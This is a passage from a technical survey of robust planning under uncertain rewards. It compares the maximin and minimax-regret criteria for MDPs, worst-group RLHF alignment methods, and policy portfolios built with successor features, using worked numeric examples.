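where α is the radius. The second term is a penalty on the size of the frequencies. In machine learning, adding such a penalty or bonus is called regularisation. How the penalty measures size depends on how the ball measures distance.

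| Ball | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | α times the largest single frequency | Discourages reliance on one state and action |
| p = 2 | α times the square root of the sum of squared frequencies | Favours spreading visits evenly |
| p = ∞ | α times the sum of all frequencies | None, because the sum is the same for every policy |

Suppose the problem is a single choice between two actions with estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is 0.3. With p = 2, always taking the first action has a worst-case value of 0.30, while taking it about 77% of the time raises this to 0.313. With p = ∞, every policy's worst-case value is 0.3 below its estimated value, so the policy that is best under the estimate also has the highest worst-case value.

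*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* uses this link to handle rewards that depend on each other across states. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues note that searching for a worse reward is simpler when the set is a ball. They also show that a hard limit can be written as a worst case. Suppose a clinic wants to maximize symptom relief while keeping the return on avoided weight gain at 0.5 or higher. The adversary chooses a weight ξ, and the planner loses ξ for each unit below 0.5 and gains ξ for each unit above it. If ξ can be anything from 0 to 1, the maximin policy uses A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise. Its symptom relief is 0.575, and its return on avoided weight gain is exactly 0.5.

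Many learning algorithms already use a related form of regularisation, adding either a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that maximising an objective with either term also maximises a worst-case value over a particular set of rewards. For a more general class of regularisers, the paper proves only that the regularised objective is a lower bound on the worst-case value.

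An algorithm with an entropy bonus may still leave some users unprotected. The corresponding set allows for errors around one estimated reward, so it has the same weakness as a ball when users truly disagree. The errors are also averaged over the states that the policy visits, so the set depends on the policy, whereas R is fixed before the designer chooses a policy.

The paper's main contribution is to remove redundant rewards from the set. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An adversary that searches for bad rewards by trial and error can waste effort moving between these equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues replace each group of equivalent rewards with a single representative and prove that this does not change the worst-case value.

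The proof assumes that the added terms leave each policy's value unchanged, for example because Φ is 0 at a common starting state. It needs this assumption because the worst-case criterion depends on the level of the values as well as the ranking. Suppose there is a single choice between two actions, and each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0. If we subtract the average of the two rewards from both, the only maximin policy is to choose each action with equal probability. If we instead subtract the second reward from both, the only maximin policy is to always take the second action.

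On eight simulated control tasks and video games, the new method scored 9% to 38% higher than the standard one with the entropy bonus and 12% to 108% higher with the KL penalty. These scores use the original reward, so they do not measure worst-case value. On a small grid task, the new method reached a clearly higher worst-case return than the standard one. The convergence proof does not cover the neural networks used in the larger tasks.

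### Worst-group training of language models

Developers often train one language model for many users with different preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well on the reward model. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. In this setting, the policy gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt.

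*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model cannot fit groups with different preferences, because it learns an average weighted by the groups' sizes. The lower bound on a group's resulting loss increases as its preferences become more distinct and as its share of the data falls. In the paper's example, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on the pooled preferences generated very positive reviews without regard to length.

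Their solution sorts people into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and maximises the lowest value across the groups. They report better results than existing methods with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small by current standards. The list of groups is finite, but the reward set is in effect convex, for the reason given earlier for a single fixed policy.

The least favourable reward can be an average of several groups' rewards, so training for one group alone does not always give the maximin policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), which builds on *MaxMin-RLHF*, claims instead that this reward always belongs to a single group, so a developer can identify that group and train only for it. Suppose there are two groups and two responses, each group gets a reward of 1 from a different response and 0 from the other, and the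 original model chooses between them evenly. Leaving the model unchanged gives each group 0.5, which is the maximin solution, and the least favourable reward is the average of the two groups' rewards. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training for the first group alone lowers the second group's expected reward to 0.27. Training for one group works only if the best policy for that group gives every other group at least as much expected reward as it gives that group.

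Later work does not require the developer to specify a fixed list of groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and optimises for the worst case over preference models close to the training data. A minority with very different preferences is protected only if this set of preference models is large enough to include theirs.

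Recent work also questions whether everyone should get the same policy. Suppose response X is worth 0.20 to one group and 0.90 to another, while response Y is worth 0.25 and 0.30. Maximin chooses Y, which raises the first group's value by 0.05 and lowers the second's by 0.60. The sets here are accurate, so changing their shape would not help. The problem arises because maximin compares the groups' values directly, whereas regret compares each group's result with the best it could have had.

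*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) calculates the training signal by comparing each response's reward with past rewards from users with similar preferences. The standard method instead compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, as if all the rewards reflected the same preferences. The new method preserves differences in preferences that pooling rewards can hide, but it doesn't guarantee any group a minimum value.

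Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do give every group a guarantee. Their policy takes a user's group memberships as an input, and the groups can overlap. They measure distortion, which is the average value a group would get from its best fixed policy divided by what it actually gets, so 1 means that the group does as well as under that policy. The algorithm learns from one comparison per user and ensures that, within each group, people would not on average clearly prefer any fixed alternative. With enough data, this limits every group's distortion to

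(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The limit is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. It rises with β because nearly certain choices reveal little about how strongly someone prefers a response.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. The group with the highest distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same policy. Part of this improvement comes from knowing each user's groups, which Nash learning does not use. Because the test had only four options, it is also weak evidence of how the method would perform with the much larger choice of responses available to a language model.

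## One policy judged by its worst-case regret

In the example of responses X and Y, the maximin choice was Y, which gives the second group 0.60 less than X does and the first group only 0.05 more. A designer who wants to minimize the largest expected loss, relative to each group's preferred response, would instead have the model give X 12 times out of 13, so that each group's expected loss is about 0.046.

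Regan and Boutilier define this criterion for MDPs in three steps. The regret of a policy f under a reward r is the gap between f and the best policy g for that reward:

regret(f, r) = max over g of (r · g) − r · f

The maximum regret of f is the largest gap for any user:

MR(f) = max over r in R of regret(f, r)

The minimax regret of the reward set is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

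MMR = min over f of MR(f)

If a policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy is better by more than δ for any user in R. The idea of judging a choice by its maximum regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

### What the criterion corrects

A policy has regret under a reward function r only if another policy has a higher value under r. Unlike maximin, regret therefore does not penalise a policy merely because every policy does badly under r.

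With the earlier box of rewards for mild and severe weight gain, maximin could not rank two policies because the worst-off user gets no reward from either. The first policy leads to eight months of mild weight gain and two of severe, and the second to three of mild and seven of severe. That user has no regret under either policy, so they don't affect the maximum regret. If these are the only two policies, each has a maximum regret of 5, and choosing between them with equal probability reduces it to 2.5. Once the designer adds the expert's statement that mild weight gain is better than severe, the first policy is better for every user and its maximum regret is 0.

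Regret also doesn't depend on the level of a user's rewards. If the designer adds a constant to every reward, the values of f and its rival g rise by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. Suppose we add 0.3 to the symptom relief of all four policies in the running example. The maximin policy changes from a mixture of A and B to an even mixture of B and D, although nothing about the treatments has changed. The minimax regret policy stays the same. The shaping terms described earlier don't affect regret either, because they shift every policy's value equally.

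### The two criteria on the four policies

The largest regret occurs at an extreme point of the reward set, so with all weights allowed, the designer only has to check w = 0 and w = 1. The best values at those weights are 0.8 and 0.7. The maximum regrets are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.6 for D, so without randomisation B is the best choice, as it was under maximin.

If the designer uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the regret is 0.3(1 − p) at w = 0 and 0.1 + 0.4p at w = 1. Both equal about 0.214 when p = 2/7. The minimax regret policy therefore uses A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7.

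| | Maximin mixture | Regret mixture | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 1/7 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Return vector | (0.543, 0.543) | (0.586, 0.486) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Worst-case value | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.5 |
| Regret at w = 0 | 0.257 | 0.214 | 0.3 |
| Regret at w = 1 | 0.157 | 0.214 | 0.1 |
| Maximum regret | 0.257 | 0.214 | 0.3 |

The regret mixture uses A more often because patients who care only about symptoms could have had 0.8, while those who care only about weight could have had 0.7. Compared with the maximin mixture, it gives patients with w below 3/7 up to 0.043 more and patients with a higher w up to 0.057 less. Neither criterion aims for a high average, and if w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the regret mixture averages 0.536, slightly below 0.543 for the maximin mixture and 0.55 for B.

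As with maximin, the guarantee applies before the draw, so it limits only expected regret. A patient with w = 1 has a two in seven chance of getting A, and then loses 0.5. No single policy has a lower limit than 0.214, but this is not very reassuring, since it is 27% of the best value available to a patient with w = 0 and 31% of the best available to one with w = 1.

### Why working backwards fails

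Working backwards through the stages would let the adversary choose a new reward function at each stage, which can hide real differences between policies.

Suppose each phase offers two drugs, one that returns (1, 0) and one that returns (0, 1). The earlier policy uses one drug in the first phase and the other in the second. Its maximum regret is 1, because a patient with w = 0 or w = 1 could have had 2. If the adversary can choose again in the second phase, it picks w = 1 and then w = 0, and the policy appears to lose 2. Always using the same drug can lose 2 even when w is fixed, so the stage-by-stage calculation gives both policies the same maximum regret.

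Regan and Boutilier therefore optimise over the whole course of treatment at once, using visitation frequencies. If R consists of the weighted averages of a few basis rewards, this is easy. The designer solves one ordinary MDP for each basis reward rᵢ to get its best value V*(rᵢ), and then solves a linear program:

minimise δ, subject to V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ · f ≤ δ for every basis reward rᵢ

with the usual flow conditions on f. With three basis rewards, that means three planning problems and one linear program.

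### A growing list of rivals

A box or another polytope with many corners would need too many of these constraints. Regan and Boutilier's method, constraint generation, starts with a short list and adds constraints as it needs them. Each entry is a pair (rᵢ, gᵢ), where rᵢ is a reward function and gᵢ is a rival policy that is best for it. The method alternates between two problems:

1. The master problem is a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest regret against the pairs on the list.
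2. The subproblem searches the whole of R for the pair that gives this policy its largest regret, and adds it to the list.

If the subproblem finds no regret larger than the master problem's δ, the policy is optimal and the method stops.

In the four-policy example, suppose the list starts with the pair (w = 1, D). The master problem returns D, with a regret of 0. The subproblem shows that a patient with w = 0 would lose 0.6 by getting D instead of A, so the pair (w = 0, A) is added to the list. The master problem now returns 2/7 A and 5/7 B, with δ = 0.214. The subproblem gives no regret larger than this, so two pairs were enough.

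The designer can also stop early with a known bound on the error. The master problem includes only some of the constraints, so its δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret. The subproblem gives the true maximum regret of the current policy, which is an upper bound. After the first round in the example, the designer knows only that the minimax regret lies between 0 and 0.6.

### The difficult half of the calculation

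The master problem is barely harder than an ordinary MDP. The subproblem is the bottleneck because it requires choosing a reward and a rival together. Either choice is easy on its own. For a fixed reward, solving an ordinary MDP gives the best rival. For a fixed rival, if the reward set is a box, each reward takes its upper bound where the rival spends more time than f and its lower bound where it spends less. But when both are unknown, the product r · g in the objective makes the problem neither linear nor concave.

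A simple approach is to alternate between choosing the best rival at the current weight and choosing the weight at which that rival has its largest lead, until neither changes. This search can stop before it finds the maximum regret. Suppose the current policy is B and the search starts at w = 1. The best rival there is D, and D's lead over B is largest at w = 1, where it is 0.1. The search stops there, although B's maximum regret is 0.3, at w = 0.

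Regan and Boutilier's exact version is a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, indicating whether the rival takes that action in that state. A problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 of these variables. For the action the rival takes, the rival's value in that state must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A large constant in the inequality switches this condition off for the other actions.

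They also tested a faster version, a relaxation that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. The rival's value in the solution can be wrong because it may include part of the large constant, but the reward function is still in R. The algorithm keeps that reward function and solves the ordinary MDP for it, which gives the true regret for a user with those priorities.

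However, the relaxation may miss the user with the most regret, so the method may stop too early and return a value below the true minimax regret. A designer who wants to promise users a limit on their regret should solve the exact subproblem once for the final policy to find that policy's true maximum regret.

The tests used random MDPs with 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a separate random interval for each reward. In 20 problems with 10 states, the gap between the two bounds shrank very quickly in the first rounds. The exact method's running time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, so it was feasible only for small problems. The relaxation was far faster. Over 100 runs, its average error in maximum regret did not grow with the number of states, and its average relative error in minimax regret was well under 10%. In a problem of allocating computing resources to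 servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, each calculation took less than three seconds.

Maximin took much less time on the random problems because it needs only two linear programs. But when Regan and Boutilier used both criteria while questioning simulated users, the policies chosen by regret lost far less under the users' true rewards. The comparison somewhat favours regret because the reward sets were boxes, for which maximin often gives overly cautious policies.

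### Hardness, and what a list of policies can do

The subproblem is slow at least in part because the underlying problem is hard. In 2009, Xu and Mannor proved that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards lie in a polytope (cited in Regan and Boutilier, 2010). The case above is easier because its reward set is built from a few basis rewards, and a polytope described by inequalities can have far more corners than such a set.

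The calculation is also manageable if few policies are nondominated. The worst rival is always the best policy for some reward in R, so it is always nondominated. If the designer already has a complete list of nondominated policies, for example from the πWitness search described earlier, the subproblem can take them one at a time. For each rival g on the list, it solves a small linear program:

maximise r · g − r · f over r in R

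The rival to add is the one with the largest lead over the current policy. A's largest lead over the mixture of 2/7 A and 5/7 B is 0.214, B's is 0.114 and D's is 0.214, so the mixture's maximum regret is 0.214.

Xu and Mannor had proposed using the same list in one large linear program, with a block of constraints for each rival. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on problems with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, this program took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 nondominated policies. Constraint generation with small linear programs was the fastest method and took roughly a tenth as long as the version with the mixed-integer program. These times exclude the time spent making the list.

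An incomplete list can also work. Regan and Boutilier prove that if the list contains, for every user, a policy within ε of that user's optimum, the calculated minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and the resulting policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. Leaving B off the list makes ε 0.08 but doesn't change the answer, because the worst rivals are A and D. The master problem can still use B in the mixture, since it optimises over all visitation frequencies and not just the policies on the list.

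The designer can make the list in advance. In the random problems with 256 states described earlier, the search took less than two hours on average to find the 500 policies that reduce the error to about 2%. Each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* speeds up the search for the list. For each policy it finds, the algorithm computes the linear inequalities that define the region of rewards where the policy is optimal. It then crosses each boundary into the next region and solves the ordinary MDP there. In the four-policy example, it would start with A, cross the boundary at w = 3/7 to find B, and cross the next one at w = 3/4 to find D. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, while πWitness's running time grows faster.

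An approximate version follows random straight lines through R, so it crosses at most two boundaries from each region. With 64 states, 5 actions and 4 reward parameters, there were about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The approximate version brought the error in minimax regret below 1% in 33 seconds, with a list of about 840 policies. πWitness took about four minutes to get below 5% and did not reach 1% within the 20-minute limit. Its list at 5% had 72 policies, though, because it searches first for the policies that bring the largest improvements. A shorter list makes each later regret calculation faster.

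### When the transitions are uncertain too

When only the rewards are uncertain and the policy does not observe them, the minimax regret policy needs no memory. A policy affects regret only through its visitation frequencies, and Grand-Clément shows that memoryless policies can produce all the frequencies that policies with memory can. If the transitions are uncertain, memory may help because earlier outcomes can reveal which model is correct.

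Most later algorithms address this more general problem. In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues draw a finite sample of models and use a mixed-integer program to minimise the largest regret over the sample. They choose samples whose optimal policies differ as much as possible, because similar models add little. If only the rewards vary, the limit on regret also holds for every weighted average of the sampled rewards, since regret is convex in the reward. It may not hold at the corners of a box of possible rewards if all the samples come from inside the box.

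They also propose a simpler measure, cumulative expected regret, which does let the designer work backwards if the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest. It compares each action's reward with the best immediate reward in the same state and adds up the differences. This equals ordinary regret if every state offers the same best immediate reward, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose drug 1 gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while drug 2 gives nothing now and 5 later. The cumulative expected regret is 0 for drug 1 and 1 for drug 2, even though choosing drug 1 gives a total reward 4 lower.

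Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, include the later consequences. They work with costs, but the same recursion for rewards is

regret(s) = gap(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · regret(s′)

where a is the policy's action in s. The gap is the value lost by taking a and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally from the start. For a single known model, the recursion gives the exact regret.

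The paper also claims that the recursion finds the exact minimax regret policy if the uncertainties are independent. It argues that a choice of parameters for one state and action does not restrict the choice for another. But the gap depends on the best value in later states, and therefore on the rewards there. Suppose a patient can stop treatment for a sure reward of 0.5 or continue to a second phase with two drugs, whose rewards x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1. The policy of continuing and taking the first drug has a maximum regret of 1, when x = 0 and y = 1. The recursion adds a gap of 0.5 for continuing, which requires x = y = 0, to a gap of 1 for taking the first drug, which requires x = 0 and y = 1. The total is 1.5, but no patient could lose that much, because y cannot be both 0 and 1.

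In 2023, Rigter and colleagues added a corrigendum describing an error in the original paper, so a designer should not rely on its claim of exactness. The recursion can still give a cautious upper limit, because an adversary who can change the model at every step can also keep it the same.

For dependent uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary by keeping the model fixed for blocks of n steps. They tested this on 250 random medical problems with three treatments and uncertain patient responses, and divided each policy's maximum regret by that of the worst method on the same problem. Lengthening the blocks from one step to three lowered the average score of their deterministic version from 0.60 to 0.50 but raised the computing time from 5 to 78 seconds. Policies based on cumulative expected regret scored about 0.9. The test was hard for that measure because the cost depended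 only on the patient's health on the last day, so comparing immediate costs gives no information about the earlier decisions.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the single policy with the smallest maximum regret is very hard in general. If the transition probabilities can lie in any polytope, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. The proof uses a choice between two actions. If always taking the first has a maximum regret of E and always taking the second has a maximum regret of D, the best mixture has a maximum regret of DE/(D + E). For responses X and Y, this gives the 0.046 from the start of this section. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the criterion to a small set of policies instead of a single one.

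### Objections to the criterion

Planners often like minimax rules because they do not require probabilities. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary note that this is attractive in many public-sector settings, but warn that minimax rules, including minimax regret, have potential problems.

Regret depends on the units of the objectives. If the designer doubles the scale of symptom relief, the best mixture changes from choosing A with probability 2/7 to an even draw between A and B. Maximin also depends on the units. On the doubled scale, the maximin policy uses B with probability 3/7 and D otherwise, so it moves towards avoiding weight gain while the regret policy moves towards symptom relief. They move in opposite directions because the doubling makes patients who care about weight the worse-off group under maximin, but gives patients who care about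 symptoms more to lose under regret.

Another objection to regret, which does not apply to maximin, is that a new option can change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose a new policy E has the return vector (1.1, 0), and the designer can't randomise. A patient with w = 0 could now get 1.1, so B's maximum regret rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A's stays at 0.5, and E's is 0.7. The designer therefore switches from B to A, even though no patient will get E. Randomising does not remove the effect. If E has the return vector (0.9, 0) instead, the best mixture still uses only A and B, but adding E raises the probability of A from 2/7 to 3/7.

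This looks irrational if the ranking of A and B should depend only on A and B. The defense is that regret measures missed opportunity, and E, a better treatment for symptoms, increases what some patients miss when they get B. That is convincing only if those patients could have had E, so E should not be in the model if the hospital doesn't stock the drug or the regulator hasn't approved it. The designer therefore has to choose the list of actions as carefully as the reward set, especially if someone who prefers A can influence the list.

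Minimising maximum regret can also leave some users with less than they need. The regret mixture gives a patient with w = 1 an expected value of only 0.486, while the maximin mixture gives every patient 0.543. If no patient should fall below a certain level, the designer can add that level to the linear program as a constraint and minimise maximum regret among the policies that meet it. With a minimum expected value of 0.5 for every patient, the best policy uses A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise. Its maximum regret is 0.225, only 0.011 higher than without the constraint.

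## A few policies, or one that takes the priorities as an input

The best mixture of A and B has a maximum regret of 0.214, and no other single policy does better. If the designer can deliver two policies and each patient gets the one that suits them better, the maximum regret falls to 0.082.

### Choosing two policies

For a set of policies, a user's regret is the gap between the best policy of all and the best one in the set:

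regret(set, r) = V*(r) − max over f in the set of r · f

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* defines the regret of a set in the same way for uncertain transitions. On their own, A and D have maximum regrets of 0.5 and 0.6, but together they have a much lower maximum regret because they perform poorly for different patients.

| Policies | Maximum regret | Weight of the patient who loses most | Worst-case value |
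|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and D | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.543 |
| A and D | 0.082 | 6/11 | 0.473 |
| A, B and D | 0 | – | 0.543 |

The pair with the lowest maximum regret doesn't include B, although B is the best single policy without randomisation. A designer who starts with B and then adds the most useful second policy ends up with A and B, which have a maximum regret of 0.10. Adding one policy at a time therefore doesn't always give the best set.

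Checking the extreme points is no longer enough either. As with the incomplete lists of policies described earlier, the designer also has to check every weight at which the best policy in the set changes, such as w = 6/11 for A and D.

The policies in the set can also be random. If the first uses A with probability 5/6 and B otherwise, and the second uses B or D with equal probability, the maximum regret is 0.05. As before, this figure limits only the expected loss before the draw.

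A and B are the best pair for worst-case value, guaranteeing 0.543. A single policy that mixes A and B guarantees the same amount, and a complete coverage set can't guarantee more, because no policy gives a patient with w = 3/7 more than 0.543. When the reward set is convex, offering more policies never raises the worst-case value above what the best single randomized policy achieves. It does help patients with other values of w, such as someone with w = 0, who gets 0.8 from the pair but only 0.543 from the mixture. The pair also avoids choosing anyone's treatment at random.

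This result depends on the patients with w between 0 and 1. If every patient has w = 0 or w = 1, the best pair is A and D, which guarantees 0.7. But the choice of a single policy was the same with or without the patients in between.

### Reusing stored policies for a new user

A return vector describes a policy from the start of treatment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store more detail: for each policy, the return vector that follows each action in each state. They call these vectors successor features. If φ(s, a) lists the basis rewards for taking action a in state s, the successor features of a policy π are

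ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ψ(s′, π(s′))

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is the usual equation for a policy's value, with a vector in place of a single number, so standard learning algorithms can estimate it. For a user with weight vector w, the value of taking action a and then following the policy is w · ψ(s, a). A new user requires new dot products but no new planning.

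The designer could use these values to pick one stored policy for the whole treatment. Barreto and colleagues instead combine the policies with a rule called generalised policy improvement. In each state, it looks at every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

choose the a that maximises (max over i of w · ψᵢ(s, a))

The earlier two-stage problem, where drug X leads to a further choice in state 1 or state 2 and drug Y does not, shows the difference. Suppose the designer has stored only the best policies for w = 0 and w = 1. Both start with X and never use B. For a patient with w = 0.56, the better of the two is worth 0.47, while Y is worth 0.52.

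Generalised policy improvement finds Y, because the successor features also cover actions that the stored policies do not take. At the first decision, it compares Y's 0.52 with X's 0.47 and chooses Y. It can also choose B in state 1. Over all weights, the largest loss is about 0.007, compared with 0.053 for picking one of the two stored policies. The remaining loss occurs because neither stored policy follows X with B, so the rule undervalues X. It recommends Y for weights from 0.44 to 0.71, although Y is best only from 0.50 to 0.67.

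Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state, if the stored values are exact. If each stored value can be wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9.

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best policy for the new user. If wⱼ are the weights for which the designer computed the stored policies, the loss is at most

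(2/(1 − γ)) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the largest length of φ(s, a). The loss is therefore small if the library already contains a policy for someone with similar priorities. The limit can be loose, however. Suppose two basis rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new user has weights (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest stored policy is for (0.6, 0.4). With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the theorem allows a loss of 4, when no policy can be worth more than 10. The argument used earlier for a missing objective gives a limit of 2.

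In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and collected three kinds of objects on its way to a goal. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent averaged more than twice the return of an existing method for reusing policies, which averaged about twice the return of learning without reuse. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 targets also improved on the other 8. However, the basis rewards included the distance to all 12 targets, so the new tasks were new combinations of known objectives.

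A library also takes up memory. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already covered. Stored policies can also speed up learning new ones. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) initialises a new policy's successor features by copying those of the stored policy that performs best under the new weights. While learning, the agent mostly follows generalised policy improvement and takes some random actions to explore.

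### Adding the policy that the worst-off user needs

Generalised policy improvement makes better use of a library but does not determine which policies should be in it. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, build the library by repeatedly looking for the worst-off user:

1. Find the best policy for a random reward function in R, and put it in the set.
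2. Find the reward function in R for which the best policy in the set has the lowest value.
3. Solve the ordinary MDP for that reward function.
4. If the new policy is better for that reward function than every policy in the set, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. Most of the computation is in step 3.

Suppose the search starts with D in the four-policy example. The worst-off patient has w = 0 and gets 0.2, so the algorithm adds A. With A and D in the set, the worst-off patient has w = 6/11 and gets 0.473, so it adds B. With A, B and D, the worst-off patient has w = 3/7 and gets 0.543. No policy gives this patient more, so the search stops.

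Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly raises the worst-case value and that, when the search stops, adding any single policy would not raise it further. If step 3 is exact, the final set also has the highest worst-case value of any set, including sets that differ from it in several policies. This is because the final set already gives its worst-off user as much as that user's best policy would, and no set can give them more.

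They also prove that the designer can discard all policies except those that are best for the final worst-off user without lowering the worst-case value. In the example, this removes D and leaves A and B. A patient with w = 1 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.7, but this loss does not change the worst-case value.

The experiments use a ball of radius 1 as the reward set, which allows negative weights and so affects who the worst-off user is. In a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of items, five features indicate which kind of item, if any, is in the current square. Exactly one feature is 1 at each step, and the paper scales values so that each policy's return vector sums to 1. A user who gives every feature a weight of −1/√5 therefore gets about −0.45 from every policy. No set of policies can have a higher worst-case value than this, even though the user who imposes the limit is indifferent between policies.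 That user has no regret, so a search based on regret would ignore them.

The sets were still useful to other users. Zahavy and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler methods, training a policy for each feature in turn and training policies for random rewards. They tested all three on 500 random reward functions, using the best policy in the set for each one. Their algorithm needed 4 policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while the other methods needed 7 and 9. They also ran the algorithm on six simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, with rewards that were weighted sums of positions and speeds. The worst-case value rose as the sets grew, and the policies produced visibly different movements.

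Zahavy and colleagues note that if the weights lie in a box and the features are never negative, the worst-off user is always the one with every weight at its lower limit. There would then be no reason to search for more than one policy for that user.

### Portfolios with a guarantee

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* illustrates how many policies a designer needs to keep every user's regret below a chosen limit, using a machine part that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The designer can calibrate the part in steps of 1/8, and a calibration of c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With only one calibration, the smallest possible maximum regret is 1/4, at c = 1/2. Three evenly spaced calibrations reduce it to 1/16 and five reduce it to 1/64, so halving the spacing divides the maximum regret by four.

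Here the uncertainty is in the transitions, which makes the problem harder. A patient can compare treatments directly, but the system has to infer the best calibration from what happens, and the definition of regret leaves out any losses from choosing wrongly. The paper also proves that just checking the maximum regret of a given set of policies is very hard, even if the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest. With two objectives and known transitions, that check only requires solving one ordinary MDP at each weight where the best policy in the set changes, and one at each end of the range of weights.

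Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a different kind of disagreement. A policy affects N stakeholders, and the decision-maker does not know how to combine their results x₁, …, x_N into one score. The options are the generalised means

((x₁^p + … + x_N^p)/N)^(1/p)

for p up to 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest result. A portfolio here is a set that contains, for every p, a policy with at least a fraction α of the best possible score. The algorithm starts with a low p, finds how far p can rise before the current policy may fall below α, and adds the best policy for the new p. The number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It does not depend on the number of stakeholders. In a public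 health example with α = 0.6, three policies were enough, and they had different effects on different age and education groups.

These portfolios can serve someone who wants balance, but they treat all the objectives alike. Among the four policies, B has the highest score for every p, so a portfolio containing only B is perfect by this standard, even though a patient with w = 0 would still lose 0.3. The method accounts for disagreement about how much to help whoever is worst off, but not about which objective matters more, which is what priority weights represent.

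*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) returns to linear weights with PALM, an algorithm designed for language models, where finding the best policy for one weight vector may require a full training run. PALM begins with a grid of weight vectors. For each one, it tracks the value of the best policy found so far and an upper limit on the value of any policy. It trains a new policy for the weight vector with the largest gap between these values, relative to the allowed error, and stops when every gap is small enough.

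Because V* is convex, the weighted average of two users' best values is one such upper limit for anyone in between. In the four-policy example, suppose it has found A for w = 0 and D for w = 1. At w = 0.5 the limit is 0.75 and the best known value is 0.5, so it solves the problem there and finds B, worth 0.55. The limits are now much lower, and the largest remaining gap is 0.05, at w = 0.75. Three runs have therefore proved that nobody loses more than 0.05 by choosing from A, B and D. (The true figure is 0, but proving this takes more runs.)

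At the end, PALM removes policies that the others make unnecessary. Kim and colleagues prove that the final portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d − 1)

policies for d objectives. Here α sets how fine the grid is near zero weights, and the value for each user is within a fraction 2μ of the best, apart from an additional absolute error. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 560 policies for two objectives and 86 million for four. In their experiments, the portfolios they report had at most six policies. The theorem shows how the worst case grows with the number of objectives, and is of little help in predicting how many policies a developer will need.

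### Networks that take the weights as an input

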